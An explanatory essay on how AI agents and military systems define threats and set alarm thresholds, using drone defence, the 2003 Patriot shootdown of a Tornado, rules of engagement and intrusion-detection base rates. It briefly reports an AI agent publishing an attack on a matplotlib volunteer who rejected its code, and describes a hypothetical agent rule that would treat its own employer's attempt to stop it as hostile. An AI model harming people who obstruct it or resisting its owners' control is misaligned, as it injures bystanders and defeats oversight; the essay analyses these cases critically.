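# How AI agents classify threats, and how overbroad threat categories escalate conflict

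## What a threat judgement consists of

A threat judgement is a decision about whether something is an attack, or the start of one, and how to respond. Radar crews make such judgements about aircraft, and security analysts make them about network traffic. AI agents (AI systems that take actions to complete tasks, beyond answering questions) now make them too. A threat category is the set of cases that a crew, an agent or a rule classifies as attacks or enemies. An overbroad category includes harmless cases as well as real attacks. An agent that uses one may block, accuse or fire on people who meant no harm, and they or their government may retaliate. This can begin an escalation, which is a rise in the level of a conflict.

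### From signal to response

Suppose an AI agent guards a fuel depot. It has a radar, a camera and a radio receiver, and it can broadcast a warning, jam a drone's control link or open fire. One evening the radar detects a small drone hovering just outside the fence. The drone belongs to a surveyor who is mapping the road.

A threat judgement starts with a signal that carries little information. A radar return, for example, gives range, direction and speed but not purpose. Defenders should therefore consider the operator, the means of control and the payload as well as the aircraft, according to a US military handbook of July 2026 summarised in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*. The agent then matches the information it has to a category, such as "hostile drone". Because the match is uncertain, the agent estimates the probability of an attack and acts if that probability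 is above a threshold.

If the estimate clears the threshold, the agent still has to choose a response. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, which covers military drone defence inside the United States, treats this choice separately from what counts as a threat. It permits actions ranging from tracking the drone and warning its operator, through disrupting or seizing control of it, to destroying it. Before taking any of the stronger steps, forces must consider identifying or warning the operator, when practicable. An AI system need not handle every step. In the handbook, it sorts and flags sensor data, and people decide what to engage.

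In the last link, the other side sees the response, which can be an accusation, and has to interpret it. Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on 22 September 2025 after people saw objects in its airspace. The next day, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident "the most serious attack" on Danish critical infrastructure (Burke and Silk, *Denmark PM*, 2025). She did not directly blame any state, but Russia still denied involvement. Nine months later the police closed the case, unable to confirm or rule out that drones had been there (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, 2026), although the Danish armed forces did conclude that drones flew over military sites in September 2025. *The Drone That Wasn't* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that police attributed one filmed sighting to a training plane and lens flare. They attributed a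 later sighting to a police helicopter, so the response may have produced some of the new signals.

### Counting the outcomes

Over a year, the agent at the depot sees 1,000 drones. Ten of them are attacks, meaning the drone carries or guides a weapon.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent raises an alarm | 9 (hits) | 99 (false alarms) | 108 |
| Agent raises no alarm | 1 (miss) | 891 (correct rejections) | 892 |
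| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A false alarm is a harmless case that the agent judges to be an attack, and a miss is a real attack that it judges to be harmless. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real attacks, and precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. If 10 of 1,000 drones are attacking, the base rate is 1%. An agent that catches 90% of the attacks and flags only 10% of the harmless drones raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so its precision is 9 in 108, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve alarms are false because harmless drones are so much more common.

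Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If the agent is well calibrated, about 5% of the drones it rates 5% likely to be attacks are attacks. But an agent that rated each of the 1,000 drones at 1% would be perfectly calibrated and still give its owners no idea which ones to worry about. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) concludes that a language model that cannot tell cases apart needs better training data or a better architecture, while one that can tell them apart but states its confidence badly needs only recalibration.

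### Three faults with one appearance

When an agent shoots down a surveyor's drone, bystanders see an unprovoked attack on a harmless machine. At least three different faults in the agent's judgement could have caused the attack.

The category may be too wide. Perhaps the depot's owners wrote that any drone near the fence without permission is hostile, and the agent is correctly 99% sure that the surveyor's drone fits this description. Raising the threshold would not help, because the error is in the description. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British jet that matched its criteria for an incoming missile. The remedy is to redraw the category, usually by adding a feature that separates the harmless cases from the attacks. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to spot AI programs that staff run without permission on company computers, paired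 such a program with a "behavioural twin" that ran the same script and made connections in the same pattern, but to a different remote service. Rules that looked only at behaviour had to flag both or neither, but a detector that also checked the identity of the remote service flagged the right one. At the depot, the equivalent might be a registered identity that the surveyor's drone broadcasts by radio.

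Alternatively, the category is sound but the threshold is too low. The owners have defined a hostile drone as one that carries or guides a weapon. The agent rates the surveyor's drone at 3%, which is a fair estimate, and fires because its orders are to fire on anything above 2%. Raising the threshold would fix this, but the agent would then miss more hostile drones. Poor calibration has a similar effect. If the agent rates a group of drones at 40% when only 3% of them are hostile, it will fire too often even with a sensible threshold.

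The response may also be too strong for the evidence, even when the category, the estimate and the threshold are all reasonable. A 3% chance of attack is enough to justify switching on a floodlight or hailing the operator. If the alarm can only trigger gunfire, the agent will shoot even at that probability. The owners then need a wider set of responses, each with its own threshold.

Accounts of real incidents seldom include enough detail to show which fault occurred. In February 2026 a US official told NPR (2026) that Customs and Border Protection had used a high-energy laser on a suspected cartel drone near El Paso, Texas, and that the object now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. The public account doesn't show whether the operators counted any slow object near the border as a cartel drone, acted on a slim probability, or had good grounds for concern but used too much force.

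### Telling the faults apart

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Let H be the share of attacks that set off an alarm and F the share of harmless cases that do. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to raise the alarm. The agent at the depot, with H = 0.9 and F = 0.1, has a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of 0.

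Lowering the threshold until c is −0.5, with d′ unchanged, would raise the expected hits from 9 to 9.6 and the false alarms from 99 to about 215. Suppose instead that 60 of the original 99 false alarms were surveyors' drones that broadcast a registered identity, and that no attacker does so. Excluding them from the category leaves 39 false alarms, loses no hits and raises d′ to about 3.0. As a rough test, discrimination has improved if false alarms fall while hits hold steady, but if they fall only as misses rise, the threshold has moved. The test is limited because a dirty camera lowers d′ just as a badly drawn category does, and neither d′ nor c measures the strength of the response.

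Accuracy scores don't distinguish how well a model separates two kinds of case from where it sets its threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small language models on a benchmark of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracy was almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool, even where it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Both separated the two kinds of case about equally well, so the first needed a lower threshold for calling the tool and the second needed a higher one.

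Attack detection is a closer parallel to the depot. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) asked five language models from 2025 to find attacks in computer activity logs. On one set of alerts, every model caught all five attacks, but the share of harmless log segments they flagged ranged from 8% to 80%. A model got credit for catching an attack if it flagged any segment of that attack's log, so a model that flagged nearly everything could hardly miss one.

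The researchers then made two changes that correspond to two of the remedies. They rewrote the instructions for the more detailed tasks to describe attackers' methods more precisely and rule out common harmless cases such as temporary files. On the task of finding stolen data, one model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, rose from 0.12 to 0.62. Where scores improved, the models raised fewer false alarms, often without missing more attacks. Separately, the researchers lowered the threshold by counting "medium" suspicion as an attack. For most models this added false alarms, often without catching more attacks. The first result only suggests that more precise instructions help, because the new instructions also told the models to reason in steps and to act as security experts. On the alert task, where the researchers had found nothing to clarify,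 the new version helped one model and hurt another.

### Specified and learned categories

The depot's owners can specify the agent's threat category in a rule or instruction that people can read, or the agent can learn it from training examples or from rewards that depend on whether its decisions are right. Nobody writes down the boundary of a learned category, so outsiders have to infer it from the agent's behaviour. A language-model agent generally has both a written instruction and learned habits that fill in whatever the instruction leaves open.

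Those habits can rely on poor cues. Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of their five models shared. In 18 of them, the models' stated reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks, though no one had told the models to treat such names as evidence of an attack. For example, a scheduled task named "clear_logs" looked incriminating, but it came from part of the data that its distributors had labelled harmless.

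Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on harmful and harmless requests under eight families of standing instructions. All 13 were readier to refuse when told to prioritise refusal than when told to prioritise answering. The instructions had a smaller effect on how well the models told harmful requests from harmless ones, and that effect varied from model to model. Clearer instructions also increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination. This seems to conflict with the gains from rewriting in the log study. A likely explanation is that the log researchers added facts about which cases are harmless, whereas much of what Gupta and Tanwisuth varied was the priority and what to do when unsure. Telling the depot's agent to "be vigilant" would then mostly lower its threshold for judging something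 a threat, while giving it a list of the surveyors who work nearby might improve its judgement.

Both kinds of category can also widen under pressure, but in different ways. A specified category widens when people rewrite the rule or read it more loosely, and a rewritten rule leaves a record. Until December 2025, US commanders at home could engage a drone only inside their installation's fence line, according to Breaking Defense (2026). New guidance removed that limit. The US Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* cites a complex drone threat as the reason and adds unauthorised surveillance to the criteria for a "threat". The department also chose not to issue "overly prescriptive engagement criteria", which leaves more of the boundary to each commander's judgement. Whether the new category is overbroad depends on how many harmless flights it includes and what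 commanders do about them, but anyone can read the change and dispute it.

If a learned category widened under pressure, no text would change. The same drone on the same path would get a higher rating because something else in the situation was different, such as a recent attack or an alarmed message from a colleague. The threshold can also shift, and the two changes are hard to distinguish. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* gives the example of a person in a dark room who presses a button on seeing a faint light. Once each missed light costs money, the person presses more often, and hits and false alarms both rise. A similar shift can happen in a model. The experiment in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) pushed the internal activity of a model that assesses damaged buildings from images along an emotional direction, which shifted how much evidence the model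 needed before it reported a hazard. Dong and colleagues moved the threshold by retraining, with no significant change in discrimination. Retraining could therefore make the depot's agent fire sooner without any change in its instructions. To find out, the owners would have to compare its responses to the same drones before and after retraining.

### When the category is too narrow

All of these remedies for false alarms can be overdone. If the depot's agent counts drones as hostile only once they cross the fence, it will leave the surveyor alone, but it will also ignore an armed drone until a few seconds before impact.

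On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 70 other people. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation. About 90 minutes before the attack, the base had received a warning that militias were discussing one. Four minutes before the explosion an unknown object appeared on the radar, and no one assessed it as a threat. The crew later described two objects they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter. Their idea of a threat was only one part of the problem. They were also exhausted and watching a friendly drone land, and the radar could not classify what it detected. But nobody ordered the base to take cover, which would have done little harm even if the object had been a bird.

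Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains that when a response does little harm and a missed threat would be catastrophic, responding can be the right policy even if 99 alarms in 100 are false. This reasoning assumes that a needless response does no more harm than a needed one. That is roughly true of taking cover, but not of firing on a neighbour's drone, because the neighbour may fire back.

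## Defining what counts as an attack

An agent's builders have to define an attack before they can set a threshold. The US Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 used too broad a definition.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado ZG710, which had just begun to descend on its way back from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The missile killed both crew members, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry.

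The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) allowed.

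Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

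The inquiry found that the Tornado had not replied because its IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the air traffic, the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

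Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that fired on the Tornado had trained mostly on generic threats, and little on Iraqi weapons or spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The American investigation placed more of the blame on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence by the crew, who had followed existing procedures. The two accounts are compatible, but if a crew can follow its procedures and still kill two allies, preventing a repeat requires changing the procedures rather than disciplining the crew.

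### Target profiles

The Patriot criteria are an example of what the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls a target profile, the set of sensed conditions that triggers a weapon. The person who activates the weapon may not know in advance what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

A target profile is always a stand-in for the thing its designers want to hit. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, has stressed this difference between the profile and the intended target. A simple example is the anti-vehicle mine, which is designed to stop tanks but detects weight or magnetism, and a loaded bus can have enough of either to set it off. The Patriot's designers wanted to stop missiles that attack radars, but the computer could only check the speed, path and silence of an approaching object.

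A profile therefore needs testing against the harmless things that will be nearby as well as the weapons it is meant to catch. The jet ZG710 was making a normal return to base at the published speeds and heights, and the Patriot battery's criteria were also normal, but the combination was dangerous. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the jet might have taken a different route if the people who wrote the return procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

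### Hostile act and hostile intent

Soldiers also work from definitions, but theirs leave far more to judgement than a target profile does. The US Standing Rules of Engagement, as set out in *Soldier Self-Defense Symposium* (Bagwell, 2019), allow troops to defend themselves against a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the forces have orders to protect. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of them. Force used to impede the forces' mission also counts as a hostile act, and the threat of such force counts as hostile intent.

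The width of this category depends on the meaning of "imminent". Under the rules, it does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. Bagwell, a retired US Army lawyer, contrasts this with the criminal law used at a soldier's trial, where self-defence requires an immediate threat of death or serious injury. If a soldier shoots a man who is burying a roadside bomb, the man may have shown hostile intent under the rules of engagement, but the soldier could not plead self-defence in court because the bomb was not about to hurt anyone. The soldier would probably have a different defence, that the law of war permits attacks on civilians taking a direct part in fighting.

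Most European forces in Afghanistan defined self-defence more narrowly than American forces did. Gaston (2017) compared American, French, German and British practice in *When Looks Could Kill*, using more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. The three European countries limited self-defence to attacks that were under way or about to happen. Their troops could sometimes fire on less direct threats, but only with a separate authorisation that commanders could restrict. American troops always had the authority to fire on such threats as part of self-defence.

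### How "imminent" stretched

One senior military lawyer told Gaston that the definition had not changed during the war in Afghanistan, but what troops looked for had. In 2002 they looked for a man with a weapon. Later the threat could be someone using a mobile phone to direct mortar fire, or a driver with a bomb in the car. Another US military lawyer, Eric Montalvo, has argued that the text changed too, because a 2005 revision made clear that an imminent threat need not be immediate.

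Soldiers then began to treat ordinary behaviour as evidence of hostile intent. Insurgents in Iraq dug holes for bombs, and one US commander said of the early years there, "Just having a shovel was enough." In Afghanistan, US soldiers shot a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can. People use these cans for water and fuel, but insurgents also used them for bombs. The man had no weapon and no bomb-making material. A platoon commander mistook the sickles of four women cutting grass on a hilltop for weapons, and his troops fired an anti-tank missile at the women. Gaston asked whether a woman who shines a light on soldiers breaking into her home at night shows hostile intent. A former senior US commander said that she does, because she is lighting them up for the enemy.

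In each case, the troops treated something that attackers sometimes do as a sign of attack, although other people did it far more often. Soldiers corrected some of these errors with experience, learning for example that Iraqi farmers dig at night to avoid the heat. A US military lawyer estimated in 2012 that perhaps a third of troops would once have judged a person digging by the road at night to be hostile, but that none would any longer.

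The category also spread to new places and weapons. Gaston describes a March 2016 US air strike that killed an estimated 150 people at a training camp of the militant group al-Shabab in Somalia. The US officially justified the strike as self-defence against an imminent attack on forces that its troops were supporting. Völkerrechtsblog's *Self-Defense or Self-Excuse* discusses a New York Times investigation that found that US personnel repeatedly relied on soldiers' self-defence as the legal basis for using force in Syria.

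Gaston's evidence doesn't establish how many deaths the wide definition caused. One investigator told her that the American use of hostile intent was among the main causes of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012, and a US Defense Department study found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were a leading cause. But US troops often served longer tours in areas of heavier fighting, and much of the comparison with other armies rests on anecdotes. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) did criticize the rule itself, in part for being too subjective and defining "imminent" too broadly.

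Bagwell explains the stretching differently. The Standing Rules gave soldiers no authority to fire on civilians who were taking a direct part in fighting, even though the law of war allowed it, so soldiers relied on self-defence as their authority instead. An agent's category could widen for the same reason. If "attack" is the only label that lets an agent act on a problem, its operators should expect it to apply that label to other kinds of problems.

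### The case for latitude

Soldiers had serious reasons for wanting a flexible definition. One British soldier told Gaston that a narrow definition created "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Narrow rules can also leave civilians unprotected. A human rights investigator said French troops in the Central African Republic had so little room to act under their rules that armed gangs taunted them with pieces of victims' bodies.

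Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (2005), a military lawyer, an infantry officer and a paralegal argued that self-defence is a skill of judgement that rules cannot replace. They believed that cautious legal briefings and pocket cards made troops afraid to fire even when they were entitled to. The three endorsed one commander's promise to judge his troops by how a reasonable service member would react in the same tense circumstances, and never by hindsight. They wanted realistic training in which troops meet civilians, friendly forces and enemies, and can tell them apart only by their behaviour.

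This argument is persuasive about blame, since a soldier with a second to decide should not go to prison for a reasonable mistake. It is less persuasive about how to define an attack, because a mistake can be reasonable each time and still recur every week until someone changes the guidance. The article also gives some evidence against leaving the definition to soldiers' judgement. One of its authors asked five soldiers at a Baghdad checkpoint when they could use deadly force, and got five different answers. The article attributes this to poor training, but vague rules could have the same effect.

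A critic on the blog Duck of Minerva raised another objection, calling the search for a more precise definition of hostile intent a technical fix for a political problem. The objection is partly right. No definition can decide whether soldiers should be breaking into homes at night, and that decision may affect civilian deaths more than the meaning of "imminent" does. But once troops or agents have been deployed, they act on whatever definition they have, so the wording still matters.

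### Rules for autonomous weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons focuses on who must approve them. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which CSIS published before the revision. The directive requires senior officials to conduct a demanding review unless the weapon is exempt, as cyber weapons are. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits.

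CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update, due by early September, was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that "autonomous weapons" had no settled meaning.

International talks have not produced a binding limit either. On 21 November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Decisions under the convention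 require consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, while most participating governments replied that its drafters did not have automated targeting in mind.

Løvold (2026), who followed the drafting from a pro-treaty standpoint, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that negotiators replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" on the final night and removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to have the new command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. For at least the next two years, the breadth of a weapon's target profile will depend mostly on the armed forces that use it and how they interpret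 existing law.

### What AI companies tell models about intent

AI companies also have to tell their models how to treat people whose purpose is unclear. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, warned against assuming bad intent on thin evidence. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response across the whole group. Claude may therefore answer a question when some senders will misuse the answer slightly, but refuse when the answer could help even one sender in a million cause a catastrophe. With other AI agents, Claude should start by assuming reasonable good faith, stay appropriately guarded and adjust to how they behave.

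The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, told models to assume by default that a user has the goals of an average, reasonable person. The exceptions were requests too dangerous to fulfil for anyone and users who made a harmful purpose clear. This presumption and Anthropic's exercise often lead to the same answer, but they differ in how the model handles ambiguous requests. Under OpenAI's presumption, it looks for evidence about the particular user, while Anthropic's exercise means it can decline a dangerous request without concluding anything about the person who sent it.

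That second idea is useful for defensive agents. The depot's agent can keep a drone away from the tanks without deciding that its pilot is an enemy. However, both companies wrote these passages mainly about requests for help. A refusal wastes some of an innocent person's time, but an agent that blocks accounts or jams drones can do much more damage, so its operators still need to define what counts as an attack.

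### Choices in drafting a definition

A definition can list the things that count as attacks or describe what an attack does. US rules of engagement do both. Commanders can declare a group hostile, after which troops may attack identified members on sight. The rules on hostile acts and hostile intent describe conduct and apply to anyone. A list is easy to check but misses new kinds of attack, while a description of function covers new kinds but requires more inference. The Patriot criteria had both kinds of weakness, because they turned a worldwide list of missiles into one general profile that a jet could fit. It is safer to define an attack by its function and then list the forms it is known to take locally.

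The drafter must also decide how many cues to require. Suppose ten of the 1,000 drones the depot's agent encounters each year are attacking, and the agent has two independent cues, each of which appears in 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless cases.

| Rule | Attacks caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 9.9 | about 188 |
| One particular cue | 9 | 99 |
| Both cues together | 8.1 | about 10 |

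Requiring both cues removes nine-tenths of the false alarms that a single cue would cause, but it misses about one more attack a year. The gain shrinks if one innocent cause can produce both cues. The UK Ministry of Defence concluded that the battery's lack of the second IFF code made the accident more likely. But if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered a second IFF query either. Information about expected flights would have been a more independent check, because it didn't depend on the same equipment.

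The definition should have a separate clause for silence, meaning a failure to broadcast an identity. Suppose that every harmless drone near the depot must broadcast a registered identity, that one in twenty fails to, and that no attacker broadcasts one. In a year the agent will meet about 50 silent harmless drones and 10 silent attackers. Silence therefore raises the probability that a drone is attacking from 1% to about 17%. That is good reason to look more closely, but five of every six silent drones are still harmless. After the loss of ZG710, the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and making the cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure. Both steps would make silence stronger evidence of an attack, because fewer friendly crews would be flying with a failed IFF without knowing it.

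Some cases will fit neither "attack" nor "harmless", so the definition needs a rule for them. Before the battle of Fallujah in 2004, US commanders and the Iraqi government spent weeks warning civilians to leave. A veteran recalls in The Free Press that troops were then to presume that any man of military age still in the city was hostile, and could kill him on sight. That rule classed every unknown man as an enemy, including any who were too ill, poor or frightened to leave. A French commander described the opposite default to Gaston: "We do not fire, unless we are sure". An agent can have a third category, "unexplained", with its own modest responses, such as watching, asking and passing the case to a person.

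Finally, a definition needs an expiry date. A narrower Patriot profile based on Iraq's known missiles would have been right only for that war, and only until Iraq acquired a new type. The troops who learned why farmers dig at night had found a fault in their working definition, but later farmers are protected only if someone adds that lesson to the guidance. An annual review, like the one the 2026 memorandum ordered for Directive 3000.09, may be too slow for an agent whose surroundings change weekly. Its operators can instead set the definition to expire after certain events, such as a new task, new neighbours or a first confirmed false alarm.

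### Rewriting a broad rule

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to update its software. The agent can edit code, send messages and suspend user accounts, and its instructions include the line "Treat interference with the task as hostile." This line resembles the part of the US rules that covers impeding the mission, but the US rules also require that the other side use or threaten force. The agent's instructions have no such condition, so "interference" covers anyone who slows the agent down.

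The rule also protects the wrong thing. The shop's owners care about their data, code and customers, and finishing the update is only a means to serve them. A rewrite can start from what needs protection, name the acts that threaten it and state what evidence the agent needs:

> Treat an event as an attack only if (a) someone has read, changed, deleted or redirected the company's data, code or passwords, or has tried to, and (b) access records show they had no permission, or the owner of the account they used denies doing it. A refusal, a delay, an error, a missing reply or an order to stop is not evidence of an attack. If something else looks suspicious, label it "unexplained", save the records, pause the affected step and ask the engineer on duty. This rule expires when the task ends or after 30 days, whichever comes first.

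Five invented cases show how the two versions differ.

| What happens | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer who maintains an outside software library rejects the agent's proposed fix. | Hostile (false alarm) | Not an attack |
| The shop's security team suspends the agent's access without giving a reason. | Hostile (false alarm) | Not an attack |
| A thief uses an employee's password to copy customer records. The update is unaffected, and the employee denies logging in. | Not hostile (miss) | Attack |
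| Files that the agent needs disappear overnight. A colleague's clean-up program deleted them, but nobody has told the agent. | Hostile (false alarm) | Unexplained: pause and ask |
| Criminals flood the shop's website with requests until the update fails. | Hostile (correct) | Unexplained: pause and ask |

Something like the first case happened in February 2026, when an AI agent published an attack on a matplotlib volunteer who had rejected its code. The second case matters most for the owners' control of the agent, because under the broad rule an agent would class its own employer's attempt to stop it as hostile.

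The third case shows that the broad rule also misses some attacks. The thief steals customer records without obstructing the update, so the agent has no reason to react. A definition based on the agent's task will miss any attacker who doesn't interfere with that task.

The narrow rule does worse on the flood because nobody has read or changed anything, so the agent pauses and asks while the website is down. Adding "made a service unavailable" to part (a) would not be enough, because anyone may visit a public website, so each request is permitted under part (b). Dropping part (b) for floods would catch the criminals, but it would also classify a rush of customers on a sale day as an attack. The owners could instead let the agent limit the rate of requests whenever traffic is too heavy, whatever the cause. The agent could then protect the site without deciding whether the visitors are enemies.

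Five cases can expose gaps in a rule, but they can't show how often it will fail. The narrow rule also depends on good access records and an engineer who answers. If nobody is on duty at night, every "unexplained" event will pause part of the work until morning, and the owners will be tempted to widen the definition of an attack so the agent can act alone.

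## Setting the alarm threshold when attacks are rare

The online shop's new rule defines an attack, but its agent will rarely be certain that one is under way. The agent has to act on a probability, so the owners must decide how high that probability needs to be to raise an alarm. This threshold depends on how often alarms turn out to be correct and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### How often an alarm is right

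Suppose the shop's network records a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 20 of them are attacks. A detector flags 99% of the attacks and only 0.1% of the harmless events. Even so, about 98% of its alarms are false, because it flags about 1,000 harmless events a day and only about 20 attacks.

Bayes' theorem explains the result. If b is the base rate, H the share of attacks that set off an alarm and F the share of harmless events that do, then

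precision = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F].

The numerator is the share of all events that are attacks and set off an alarm, and the denominator is the share of all events that set one off. With b at 20 in a million, the detector raises about 20 true alarms a day (20 × 0.99) and about 1,000 false ones (999,980 × 0.001). Precision is therefore about 20 in 1,020, or 2%.

Cutting false alarms would greatly increase the share of alarms that are real, while catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change it. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could raise only about 20 false alarms a day, which means flagging 1 harmless event in 50,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

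The same calculation is easier to extend when written in odds:

odds of attack after an alarm = b/(1 − b) × H/F.

Before the alarm, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 50,000. The alarm multiplies them by 990, to about 1 to 50. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise them to about 20 to 1, which is a reason to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposed waiting-time policies because responding to every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

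Base rates also matter when an agent learns from examples. Suppose half of its training examples were attacks, and it now rates an event on the shop's network 99% likely to be an attack. At the shop's base rate, the same evidence makes an attack only about 0.2% likely. Elkan (2001) derives this correction in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It assumes that attacks and harmless events each look the same in training and in use, and that only their proportions differ.

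### Axelsson's argument and today's alarms

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site with a few dozen users and one security officer who also had other duties. Its computers produced a million log records a day. The site had two break-ins a day, and each left traces in about ten records, so he grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten.

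At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so precision would again be about 2%. At 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms would be true if the detector caught every attack, and 58% would be true if it caught only 70% of attacks. Axelsson concluded that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of attacks they expect to catch. He checked published test results against this standard and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to meeting it.

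Axelsson's argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Studies of power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. He knew of no such experiments in computer security, so he was extrapolating from these other settings. The data breach at the US retailer Target is one well-known example of what he feared, because alerts went off and the security team did not act on them.

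More than two decades later, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the base-rate problem as a primary cause of alert fatigue. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. CIO Dive reports on a 2026 survey of 649 practitioners, commissioned by an AI security company, in which firms received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them.

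Surveys record what practitioners remember or believe. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead sorted 14.4 million actual alerts by cause. The alerts came from a US supercomputing centre between December 2020 and July 2022. Its nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
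| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that correctly matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The precision of these alerts is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as attacks, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. The lower figure depends heavily on a single break-in, which accounted for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts linked to successful attacks. Despite the large number of alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks in the longer period from 2018 to 2022 triggered no network alerts.

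Newer detectors still raise too many false alarms when attacks are rare. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) describes a neural network that caught about 99% of attacks in a benchmark and flagged about 2% of harmless events, compared with 5.5% for an older method. The paper equates this improvement to a drop from 2,750 false alerts an hour to 1,000, which it presents as enough to let an overwhelmed team function. That is optimistic, because 1,000 an hour is 24,000 a day, as many as the supercomputing centre's total alerts on its quieter days. On the shop's network, the false-alarm rate must be near 1 in 50,000 for half of all alerts to be real, so a rate of 2% would be a thousand times too high.

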